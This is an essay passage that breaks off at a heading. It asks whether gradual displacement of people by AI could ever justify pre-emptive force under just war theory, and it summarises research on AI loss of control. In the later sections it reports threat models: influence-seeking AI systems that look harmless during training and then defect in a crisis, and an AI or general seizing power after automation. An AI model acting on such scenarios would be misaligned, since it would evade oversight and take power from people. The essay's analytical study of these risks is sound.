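# Pre-emption, prevention and gradual displacement by AI: is there ever a moment of attack?

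## Pre-emptive strikes, preventive wars and Walzer's test

A pre-emptive strike is the first use of force against an attack that is imminent or that the other side is visibly preparing. A preventive war aims to stop a more distant danger, typically a rival's growing power. Either way, whoever strikes first has to justify killing people who have not yet attacked anyone. Just war theory, the tradition of religious, legal and philosophical argument about when and how states may fight, has mostly allowed pre-emptive strikes under strict conditions and condemned preventive wars. The best-known modern statement of the distinction is in *Just and Unjust Wars* by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977).

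The distinction also bears on gradual displacement by artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI will replace people step by step in work, decisions, culture and government, until people no longer steer events. This could happen without anyone firing a shot, and possibly without anyone intending it. Suppose someone then announces that the time to resist by force has come. On the usual view, a gathering attack can justify force and a shift in the balance of power cannot, so we would have to decide which of the two that person is describing.

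### Defence, pre-emption and prevention

Defence in the plain sense is a response to an attack that has already begun, as when a man punches you and you punch back, or when the Polish army fought the German invasion of September 1939.

Pre-emption moves the response slightly earlier. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise many scholars treat as the beginning of international law, gives a good everyday example. He wanted the danger to be immediate, but *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (Clough and Stiltner, 2007) recounts that he allowed a victim to strike first if an assailant seized a weapon in a way that made his intent to kill plain. The usual military example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967, when Egyptian troops had been massing in the Sinai for three weeks.

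A preventive attack comes much earlier than a pre-emptive one. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee describes the everyday version as attacking someone who has not begun to attack you, but who you believe will do so at some indefinite time in the future. A criminal court would treat that as assault. Among states, prevention has been more respectable. Britain and its allies fought the War of the Spanish Succession, at the start of the eighteenth century, over what France might become once a French prince sat on the Spanish throne.

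The usual way to separate pre-emption from prevention is imminence, the requirement that an attack be about to happen before anyone may use defensive force. Lee objects that this requirement is vague, and that it is not obvious why a difference in time should make a moral difference. He suspects that imminence stands in for something else, which may be what the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein calls an "incipient" attack, one to which the enemy has committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way. On this view, timing matters only as evidence that the enemy has started to carry out an attack. The criminal law of attempt and conspiracy works similarly, since courts punish an intention only once somebody has taken a step to carry it out.

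### Webster and the *Caroline*

Walzer places anticipatory uses of force on a spectrum. At one end is a reflex, like raising an arm to block a punch, and at the other is a war of choice against a distant danger. Daniel Webster's standard for self-defense, which he set out in response to the destruction of the steamboat Caroline, falls at the reflex end.

In late 1837 a rebellion against British rule in Canada brought a band of insurgents, many of them Americans, to Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. A privately owned American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried supplies and arms to them. On the night of 29 December 1837 a party of Canadian militia crossed to the American shore, where the *Caroline* was docked. They set it on fire and untied it, and the current carried it over Niagara Falls. One American probably died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International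 Law of Self-Defense* (2018), by the law professor Matthew Waxman. Britain called the raid a security measure that the United States had made necessary by failing to control its border, while the Americans called it an unprovoked attack on a neutral country.

The quarrel lasted for years and nearly led to war more than once before Webster became Secretary of State and set out what Britain would have to prove. He did so in a letter of 24 April 1841, and again on 27 July 1842 in a letter to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton. *Debate*, a chapter of the Canadian legal scholar Craig Forcese's history of the affair, uses the 1841 letter as its epigraph. Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders did "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Ashburton accepted the standard, and the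 two men agreed to differ about the facts.

Lawyers still cite Webster's strict formula as the rule for striking first, although it grew out of a raid that was hardly a first strike. The insurgents had occupied a piece of Canada and shelled the mainland weeks before the militia crossed the river. Waxman quotes Forcese's description of the raid as an effort "to degrade a weeks-old attack", and admits that he got this wrong in earlier writing. Scholars disagree about whether the raiders passed Webster's own test. In *The Merits of the Case*, another chapter of the same history, Forcese cites a historian who thought they hardly did, but he finds little fault with their conduct himself.

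Walzer makes a different objection, that the formula permits almost nothing. If a victim may act only when there is no time left to deliberate, he can do little more than raise his arms to shield himself, and even a brazen aggressor would hardly claim a right to make his victims wait for the first blow. In real crises, governments agonise for hours, days and sometimes weeks over whether to strike, so a rule for such crises has to cover people who have time to think.

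Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right" of member states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Some lawyers read this as banning any use of force before an attack has begun. Others argue that an "inherent" right must be the one states already had in 1945, which they say included a right to strike first when an attack is imminent.

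The dispute resumed on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli air strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Officials of both countries called the operation pre-emptive and spoke of imminent missile and nuclear threats. Chris Gevers, who teaches international law at the University of the Witwatersrand, objected in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) that dangerous capabilities are not enough to justify an attack. If they were, he argued, each state would in effect decide for itself when the Charter bound it. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department attorney, judged that the American letter to the Security Council did not identify a legal basis for the attack.

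On the other side, the retired attorney Leonard Grunstein, in *War against Iran*, listed what he took to be preparations for attack: naval deployments in the Strait of Hormuz, new missiles and drones, rehearsals of swarm attacks, and the hardening of nuclear sites. This is an ordinary argument for pre-emption, and a sceptic can dispute each item (hardening a site against bombs looks more like defence than attack). But Grunstein also made the much bigger claim that Iran had been waging war on the United States for almost 47 years, so no phase of the conflict needed fresh imminence. If that claim holds, his case doesn't depend on the list of preparations.

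### The case for fighting a rising neighbour

At the far end of the spectrum, the danger is a matter of judgment and the decision to fight is free. The government is alarmed by a change in the balance of power, the rough evenness of strength among rival states that European statesmen from the seventeenth century on saw as the guarantee of their liberty. Francis Bacon advised rulers to keep watch on their neighbours' growth in territory or trade, and wrote that "a just fear of an imminent danger, though no blow be given" made war lawful. He was thinking further ahead than hours or days, and Walzer describes his sentinels as staring into the distance in time as well as in space.

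The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, turned this outlook into criteria. He held that a neighbour becomes suspect when it has shown signs of injustice, rapacity, pride or ambition. If it is then about to receive "a formidable augmentation of power", other states may ask it for securities, meaning guarantees about its future conduct. If it resists giving them, they may use force to stop its plans.

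Vattel tailored his criteria to one case, the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the king of Spain, the last of his line, died and his throne went to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis, who had an openly expansionist record, refused to bar Anjou from the French succession as well, so France and Spain might still have become a single state. An alliance led by Britain went to war to prevent this. Although the case fit his criteria perfectly, Vattel concluded in hindsight that the allies' policy had been "too suspicious".

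Walzer thinks this afterthought should have made Vattel reconsider his criteria. The Spaniards had invited Anjou for their own reasons, and Louis's refusal to make promises about the future showed, at most, that he had hopes. If the succession drew France and Spain together, Britain could have moved closer to Austria, waited, and reassessed Louis's intentions. Walzer also denies that an augmentation of power is even the beginning of a warrant for war, because such growth "may not be politically designed at all" and so is no evidence of what anyone intends. A country can grow stronger through trade, for example, without any hostile plan.

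### Two objections to preventive war

The argument for preventive war is a calculation with two steps. The first is that the balance of power preserves liberty, so it is worth defending even at some sacrifice. The second is that a war started early, before the balance tips, will be smaller and have better odds than one started late. Anyone who accepts both steps will always prefer to fight sooner.

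Walzer replies that power shifts all the time, so if every shift is a reason for war, there will be a great many wars. Edmund Burke had this in mind in 1760 when he called the wars for the balance of power "innumerable and fruitless". Nobody can calculate when an early war is worth fighting, either. A ruler would have to know which of the attacks he feared would never have come, and he could find that out only by leaving some wars unfought. Grotius had the same worry about individuals. Clough and Stiltner relate that he cited a speech in Xenophon about men who grew afraid of one another through slander or suspicion, struck first to be safe, and did dreadful wrongs to people who had never thought of harming them.

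Lee explains how one preventive war leads to the next. Once one state has broken the norm, other governments condemn the next offender less severely, and the offender can cite the precedent as an excuse. Preventive war also weakens deterrence, which works only if a state that does not attack can expect to be left alone. If rivals expect to be attacked whatever they do, each has a reason to attack first. Lee adds that governments tend to overrate the danger from their opponents, and cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who holds that it is "almost never possible" to be certain enough of a coming war to justify starting one.

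This objection has a weakness, though. Deen Chatterjee's introduction to *The Ethics of Preventive War* summarises an argument by the philosopher Michael Blake that a particular preventive war is not necessarily wrong just because the results would be bad if every state embraced a doctrine of preventive war. Blake would keep a legal ban on states' launching such wars alone, but still allow that some of them might be morally justifiable. A forecaster with good evidence of a coming catastrophe could therefore argue that a preventive attack would do more good than harm in this case.

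Walzer's other objection does not depend on calculating consequences. The soldiers killed in a preventive war are doing nothing threatening when the attack comes; they are drilling, guarding a border or eating lunch. Walzer sees a great difference between killing them and killing soldiers who are "the present instruments of an aggressive intention", an army already "fixed in a posture of attack". Where the hostility lies only in the future, the side that struck first will always face the charge that it made war on people who were going about legitimate business. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has pursued this thought through the idea of liability. A person is liable to defensive force if they have acted in such a way that using it against them does them no wrong.

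Higher stakes weaken only one of the two objections. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration argued that terrorists and weapons of mass destruction had made waiting far more dangerous. Lee grants that this shifts the balance of harms and benefits towards prevention, though in his view not by enough. He finds the other objection unaffected, since the new weapons do not make a state liable to attack before it has started to do anything. The same applies to the argument that AI raises the stakes further. A larger danger strengthens the case for acting early, but it does not make a party that has done nothing liable to attack.

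### Sufficient threat

Walzer therefore draws his line later than Bacon does, but well before Webster's last instant. He calls this point "sufficient threat", admits that the phrase is vague, and uses it to cover an intent, a preparation and a situation, each of which replaces one of Vattel's criteria.

Walzer's test requires a manifest intent to injure. Vattel accepted a bad record, meaning earlier signs of rapacity and ambition, but Walzer wants signs that are current and particular. Bacon's prudent ruler assumes that his neighbours mean harm. Walzer calls that assumption cynical, a piece of worldly wisdom that nobody does or could live by. He cites the dictionary, which defines threatening as holding out an injury or declaring that one means to inflict it, and concludes that "I can only be threatened by someone who is threatening me". Fear alone does not establish a threat, however reasonable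 the people who feel it. He also sets aside, in parentheses, "the dangers of natural disaster", an exclusion with large consequences for any danger that nobody intends.

Walzer also requires active preparation, enough to make the intent a positive danger. This replaces Vattel's augmentation of power. Growing rich or seeing a friendly prince crowned next door makes a state more able to do harm, but doesn't show that it is getting ready to, as calling up its army and moving it to the frontier may. Walzer looks for enemies who are already "engaged in harming us", and he thinks a state can be doing this through its threats before it has hurt anyone physically. His condition is looser than Dinstein's incipient attack, since a government can prepare in earnest and still turn back.

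Finally, waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly magnify the risk. Walzer asks whether the danger is growing now, not whether a neighbour would give guarantees about the future, as Vattel did. This condition includes the old requirement that war be a last resort. If some measure short of war offers nearly as much hope, a state ought to prefer it, though Walzer declines to say in advance which measures or for how long. Lee doubts that a preventive war could ever meet this condition, because an attack that lies in the indefinite future always leaves time to negotiate, find allies or strengthen deterrence.

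A claim has to satisfy all of these conditions at once, because the danger of waiting could be used by itself to defend any preventive war. The planners of any such war could say that it was better to fight now than later at worse odds, and most of them probably believed it. Walzer's test is stricter than Bacon's position because it also requires an enemy who intends harm and is preparing to do it.

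Vattel's criteria concern the past and the future, and Webster's formula concerns the immediate moment. Walzer is concerned with what he simply calls the present, a period in which one can still make choices and already feels cornered. He does not say how many days it lasts. Grotius had allowed for something similar, remarking that no point, moral or material, is entirely without breadth.

Walzer also does not list threatening acts, because an act's meaning depends on its setting. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements, border incursions and naval blockades may or may not count as threats. He is firmer about what does not count. Leaders who rant and boast are not threatening anyone unless they also offer injury in some material way. Insults and provocations are not grounds for war either. An ordinary arms race is not a threat unless one side breaks an openly or tacitly agreed limit. Even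 hostile acts that involve some violence may be a way of keeping a quarrel small, so he warns against reading them too quickly as the start of a war.

Critics have objected most strongly to the word "manifest". The Bush administration observed in its 2002 National Security Strategy that lawyers had usually tied imminence to a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argued that terrorists and rogue states would never give such a sign, because they can hide their weapons and use them without warning. President Bush asked the following year since when terrorists and tyrants had politely put anyone on notice. The objection has some force, because a test that relies on open signs of hostility favours an enemy who is good at hiding them.

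But the proposed repairs greatly weakened the requirement of imminence. Clough and Stiltner quote the Catholic writer George Weigel, who held that the nature of certain regimes makes their mere possession of weapons of mass destruction, or their attempt to get them, an imminent danger. They also quote the theologian Stephen Strehle, for whom the "mere possibility" that Iraq might pass weapons to terrorists was enough. Once possibility counts as imminence, the requirement no longer excludes anything. In a 2006 preface, Walzer rejected the invasion of Iraq because he thought military action must respond to the evil that people are doing, not to the evil they are capable of or did in the past. Presumably a secret plan could still meet this standard, but only if somebody uncovered it, and he offers no substitute for the evidence when nobody can.

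### From 14 May to 5 June 1967

Walzer works out his conditions using the three weeks before the Six Day War, and he regards the Israeli attack as a clear case of a justified first strike.

In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials circulated reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. United Nations observers on the scene confirmed almost immediately that the reports were false. Egypt nevertheless put its armed forces on maximum alert on 14 May and began a major build-up in the Sinai, the desert peninsula on Israel's south-western border. This was military preparation, or the beginning of it, but by itself it proved little about Egypt's intentions, since governments put armies on alert out of fear as well as ambition.

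On 18 May Egypt expelled the United Nations Emergency Force, the peacekeepers in the Sinai and the Gaza Strip, and kept sending reinforcements. A government that wanted only to protect itself would have had some reason to keep that buffer. Then on 22 May President Nasser announced that the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, were closed to Israeli ships. Other countries had recognised the straits as an international waterway since the Suez War of 1956, and Israel had said repeatedly that it would treat a closure as a cause for war, so Nasser could have had little doubt how Israel would take it. At this point Egypt's intent begins to show in its actions. Walzer considers dating the war from 22 May but decides against it, partly because the Israeli cabinet was still arguing about whether to fight, and partly because he thinks that whoever begins the violence always owes a justification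 for it.

On 29 May Nasser declared in a major speech that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Under Walzer's rule about boasting, such a speech is not a threat by itself, but he counts this one as strong evidence of intent because it came with an army on the border and a blockade in force. Nasser's statement was still conditional on war breaking out. On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan flew to Cairo and signed a treaty that placed his army under Egyptian command in the event of war. Syria had already agreed to a similar arrangement and Iraq joined on 4 June, so the preparations now extended along all of Israel's land borders except the one with Lebanon. Israel struck on the morning of 5 June.

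The harm from waiting built up over the whole period, so it has no single date. It came from a difference between the two armies. Egypt had deployed long-service regulars, who could stay on the border indefinitely. Israel could match them only by calling up reservists, and no country can keep a large part of its workforce in uniform for long. Diplomats tried to get the straits reopened, but Western governments would not put pressure on Egypt, and each day of talks left Israel looking more alone. Frightened people emptied the food shops, and workers dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. Walzer takes this as a nearly classic example of Bacon's "just fear", because the danger was real and Nasser intended to create it.

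Egypt argued that a state of war with Israel had existed all along and that its moves in May needed no further excuse. Walzer answers that the same state of war would have excused Israel's first strike. His answer applies equally to the argument that there has been a 47-year war with Iran, since that war would also have entitled Tehran to strike first at any time.

Walzer concedes that Egypt probably did not intend to begin the war. Israel later published captured plans for an invasion of the Negev, its southern desert, but he thinks they were probably meant for a counter-attack or for a first strike at some later time. Nasser would almost certainly have considered it a great victory to keep the straits closed and his army in place without fighting. On Walzer's account, then, Israel was the victim of aggression and had good reason to strike first, even though Egypt was probably not about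 to attack.

Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002) describes an Egyptian plan for an offensive, code-named Dawn, which commanders had set for 27 May and Nasser called off shortly beforehand. *The Six-Day War and Israeli Self-Defense* (2013), by the legal scholar John Quigley, argues from declassified documents that the American, British, French and Soviet governments all knew the Arab states were not about to attack. Both accounts can be true, because Nasser had cancelled Dawn more than a week before Israel attacked. If Oren is right, the Egyptian preparations were more serious than Walzer knew. Quigley's account is hard to reconcile with Walzer's remark that foreign observers readily agreed that Israel was in danger, unless a state can be in danger without being about to be attacked.

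Walzer separates the intent to injure from a plan to attack, which makes his idea of intent broader than the contrast with Vattel suggests. On his reading, Nasser meant to leave Israel permanently exposed, and that exposure was itself the injury. Walzer says it would have been more than a shift in the balance of power, because it would have opened Israel to attack at any time, and only a determined enemy would have hoped to bring it about. That seems right about 1967, but it means an adversary can meet the condition by deliberately making someone else helpless, even with no plan to strike. People who fear displacement by AI may find this encouraging, because helplessness is what they fear, but the argument depends mostly on the helplessness being deliberate.

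In May 1967 Israel knew who had closed the straits, and it could count his troops and estimate how many weeks it could keep its own reservists mobilized. Without an identifiable opponent, visible forces and a limited time to act, it is hard to say how much of Walzer's test still applies. The test may presuppose an enemy, a plan and a short period of time.

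## Describing the displacement: how people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of people slowly losing control to AI, and it involves no enemy or plan. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because all three need people to do the work and the thinking. If AI removes that need, people could become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is what they mean by disempowerment.

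*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, though nobody has robbed him. On this definition, people could lose control if AI disrupted something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if the AI gained no control itself.

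### Why institutions need people

In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year, for more than a century. Consumer spending is around 70%. (The figures overlap because one counts income and the other counts spending.) People mostly get their money by working, and firms that want that money have to make things people will buy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the customer through farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas. Most of them work for their own pay and have no particular interest in whether the customer gets it.

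Governments also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. States funded by oil revenue seem to support the argument, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite and listen less to everyone else.

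Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. This limit was loose, since many harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries, but it would not apply at all to a belief that AI systems could spread among themselves.

Being needed is not much protection by itself. Slave owners, for example, needed their slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems which relied on people have still seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. They claim only that this reliance gave people some influence, and that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

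Pensioners do little paid work, but they still fare rather well, and politicians court them. This probably doesn't refute the argument, because pensioners vote in a state that working people still staff and pay for, and most of those working people expect to grow old. But it suggests that the mechanism applies to whole populations, since a single group could keep its political power for a long time after losing its economic usefulness.

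### How competition replaces them

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator does the sums, but somebody still has to know which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, which would leave people without more complex work to move on to.

Firms would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. An employer can copy an AI system for the cost of running it, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for people, few of which apply to software. A company that has people review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Once workers and firms expect a skill to become obsolete, they stop investing in it, so people become less useful even before AI replaces them.

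Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims handlers with AI because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. The company intends only to stay competitive, but the handlers lose their wages and, with them, most of their say over what the economy produces. If the same thing happens in most occupations, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI companies, so it has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters can no longer follow or check the result. AI also produces and selects most of what people read and watch, so people have less influence over what their neighbours believe and want.

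Taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income would reduce the economic problem. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. This would give the government leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. Asking the state to protect citizens from manipulative AI-made media similarly gives it more power over what they learn about it. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that resists these changes may keep its institutions healthy but still fall behind countries that accept them.

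So the usual checks between institutions are less reassuring than they look, since each relies on another institution under the same pressure. Some remedies might still work. A state that pays its citizens an income may still have an army and a civil service full of people, who keep the influence that comes from being needed. A lot depends on how completely AI replaces people. If some essential work still needed them, those workers could strike, and governments would have to listen.

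Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process can run "without any coordinated power-seeking". Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks, and each owner might have an ordinary reason for asking. They do not rule out AI systems also scheming against people, but they argue that preventing this would not be enough, because competition alone can cause people to lose control.

### Rich and powerless, or just powerless

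The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth in absolute terms, and may get much richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They live off investments or public payments. Crime is low and public services work well. Elections take place, but officials and voters have little effect on what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their communities are still marginal within modern states.

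Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot reliably meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy grew quickly. Governments might treat their citizens as a nuisance to manage. At the extreme, people could die out without anyone having decided to kill them.

Relative disempowerment may be harder to recognise because it would be comfortable, and some people would deny that it wronged anyone. It could also turn into absolute disempowerment later, when those affected would have few means left to object. In either case, national income and the crime rate would be poor measures of whether people were still in charge.

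### Collapses and takeovers

Before this work, most writing on catastrophic AI risk described an abrupt catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent system escapes control and quickly causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems each do lesser harm to some part of society. These harms compound over time and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

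She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackouts, but in this one they crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust the news or one another riot. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

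Institutions break in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may go on working smoothly but no longer for people. The date of the cyberattack in her scenario is of limited help in identifying a moment of attack, because the attacker is unidentified and much of the harm that made the cyberattack so destructive had happened years earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019). It tells a story in two parts, though Christiano remarked that none of its concerns were new. The first part is about measurement. Machine learning, which trains computers on data, is good at pursuing goals that can be scored quickly. It is easier to score whether a system persuaded a voter than whether it helped him decide whom to vote for, and easier to count reported crimes than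 to prevent crime. In this story, as AI takes over more decisions, society becomes very good at producing good scores. For example, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers convince investors that their investments are having an effect on the world when they aren't.

In the ending Christiano called a whimper, people would have a vague sense that something was wrong, but he thought there might be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". He expected populist demands for reform, mostly badly aimed, and thought states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

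In the other part of the story, people lose control suddenly. Training tries out many possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system seeking influence for itself would also score well, because good scores lead people to use and trust it, so developers can't rely on scores to weed such systems out. These systems would spend years being useful and looking harmless. Then, in a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster, so many automated systems might fail together that people could not recover, and the influence-seeking ones would no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

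A commenter on the post complained that this account misleads people into thinking that no robot armies are involved. By that stage any army that mattered would consist of machines, so whoever or whatever controlled them could take what it wanted by force. The correction seems fair, because a slow decline may involve no violence for decades and still end with people facing a military power they cannot resist.

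### Three paths

These accounts have often shared a label, but they differ on who is doing the displacing, so it helps to separate three paths.

Unplanned displacement results from many separate choices, with nobody aiming at the overall outcome. This is the core case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The insurance company intends to replace its claims handlers, and a ministry may intend to automate its tax office, but neither intends for people to lose control of events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some risks from AI have no clear one. Kasirzadeh's collapse mostly fits this category too, although individuals in her scenario do plenty of deliberate harm.

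Directed displacement looks much the same from outside, but some agent intends and steers it, perhaps in secret. The agent could be a group of people or an AI system, as in Christiano's account of systems that make themselves useful to gain influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that care most about control would find AI officials attractive, because such officials would not form their own power bases or challenge orders out of conviction. A ruler who automated the police so as never to need the public's cooperation again would be directing displacement, but one who did it to save money would not, even if the public ended up in the same position.

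In displacement ending in seizure, people lose control gradually, and in the final step someone or an AI system suddenly takes power. The earlier steps may have been unplanned. After decades of uncoordinated automation, a general or an AI system might notice that no one could now stop a coup. Or the seizure may be the last step of a plan that existed from the start.

The boundaries between these paths are not sharp. A company that lobbies against AI regulation to protect its profits is probably not aiming to disempower humanity, but it is doing more than responding to prices. An agent can also begin directing a decline that started unplanned. Since an agent with a secret plan would try to look like everyone else, observers may be unable to tell directed from unplanned displacement while it is happening. Anyone who claims that AI is displacing humanity should therefore say which path they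 mean and what evidence they have. Falling employment would be evidence of displacement, but it would not show that anyone was directing it.

### Would people fight back?

The gradual accounts assume that people put up with displacement for a long time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this their main flaw. He objects that in both Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, the feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as if people could not understand their situation and organise.

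Jedlička can point to many precedents for workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. He imagines two camps forming: "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy to it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union might cope better than the United States because it has stronger welfare states and labour protections.

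The conflict could start well before AI can displace most people, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička calls the point at which expectations about AI disrupt society enough to change the course of AI the "social singularity". People who believe a prediction of human disempowerment might then act to prevent it, making the prediction false.

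His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars. But both papers leave out resistance that works. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, those who hold out lose ground to competitors, and a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could shut down unrest before it became dangerous, while in Kasirzadeh's scenario the unrest is part of the collapse.

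The reply about surveillance and weapons holds only once a government has them. Until then, the government depends on soldiers and police officers who may sympathise with the crowd. Jedlička's argument is therefore strong for the early and middle stages and weaker for the late one. But in the early stage, most people have lost little and have the least reason to revolt.

His examples also don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest erupts, seemingly out of nowhere. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely and a violent one more likely, but the underlying mechanism could still operate.

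If he is right, there may well be shooting at some point during the displacement, with identifiable attackers and a date. But it would probably be people shooting at other people over AI, which would not show that the displacement had been an attack all along. Announcements that the time to resist has come are also among the things that turn anxiety into organised conflict, so people who make them may be helping to produce the emergency they describe.

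### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The mechanism starts with work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most discussed figures. It uses American payroll records up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job loss across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people; they did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

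Whether AI caused this is still in dispute. When the first version of the study appeared, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. A review by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet establish whether AI is the cause.

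Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap is evidence only for an early step in the mechanism, in which some employers need fewer beginners. A 23-year-old who can't find a programming job has lost income and perhaps a career, but her vote counts as much as it did before.

Rising wages would not show that people will keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, a loss of control could follow a period of good wages. But wages can also rise when no loss of control is coming, so they aren't evidence for displacement either.

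A second body of evidence concerns the speed of AI development. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after eleven weeks of access to its internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, but METR gave little weight to those answers, which came from informal polls.

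Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the estimate's limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

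The acceleration matters here mainly because laws, unions and schools take years to adapt, and faster progress gives them less time. It also shows AI taking over some of the thinking in one important industry, though The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control of the process and mostly use the models as research assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If they do, Anthropic will need its own researchers less, which is the kind of change the mechanism predicts. Even then, we would not know whether the people running the company, or the public outside it, had lost the ability to stop.

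Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, as distinct from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much of what people watch and read comes from AI. They would also track how complex legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. These measures would address the question more directly than employment data, but they would need careful reading. For example, the figure for corporate decisions would be the same whether managers followed an AI system's advice because it was good or because they could no longer judge it.

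## Applying Walzer's three conditions to slow displacement

If all the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicated that people were losing control of events, and they really were, that would establish the danger. Walzer also requires someone who intends to cause it and is preparing to do so, and a situation in which fighting is the only adequate response.

### Whose intent?

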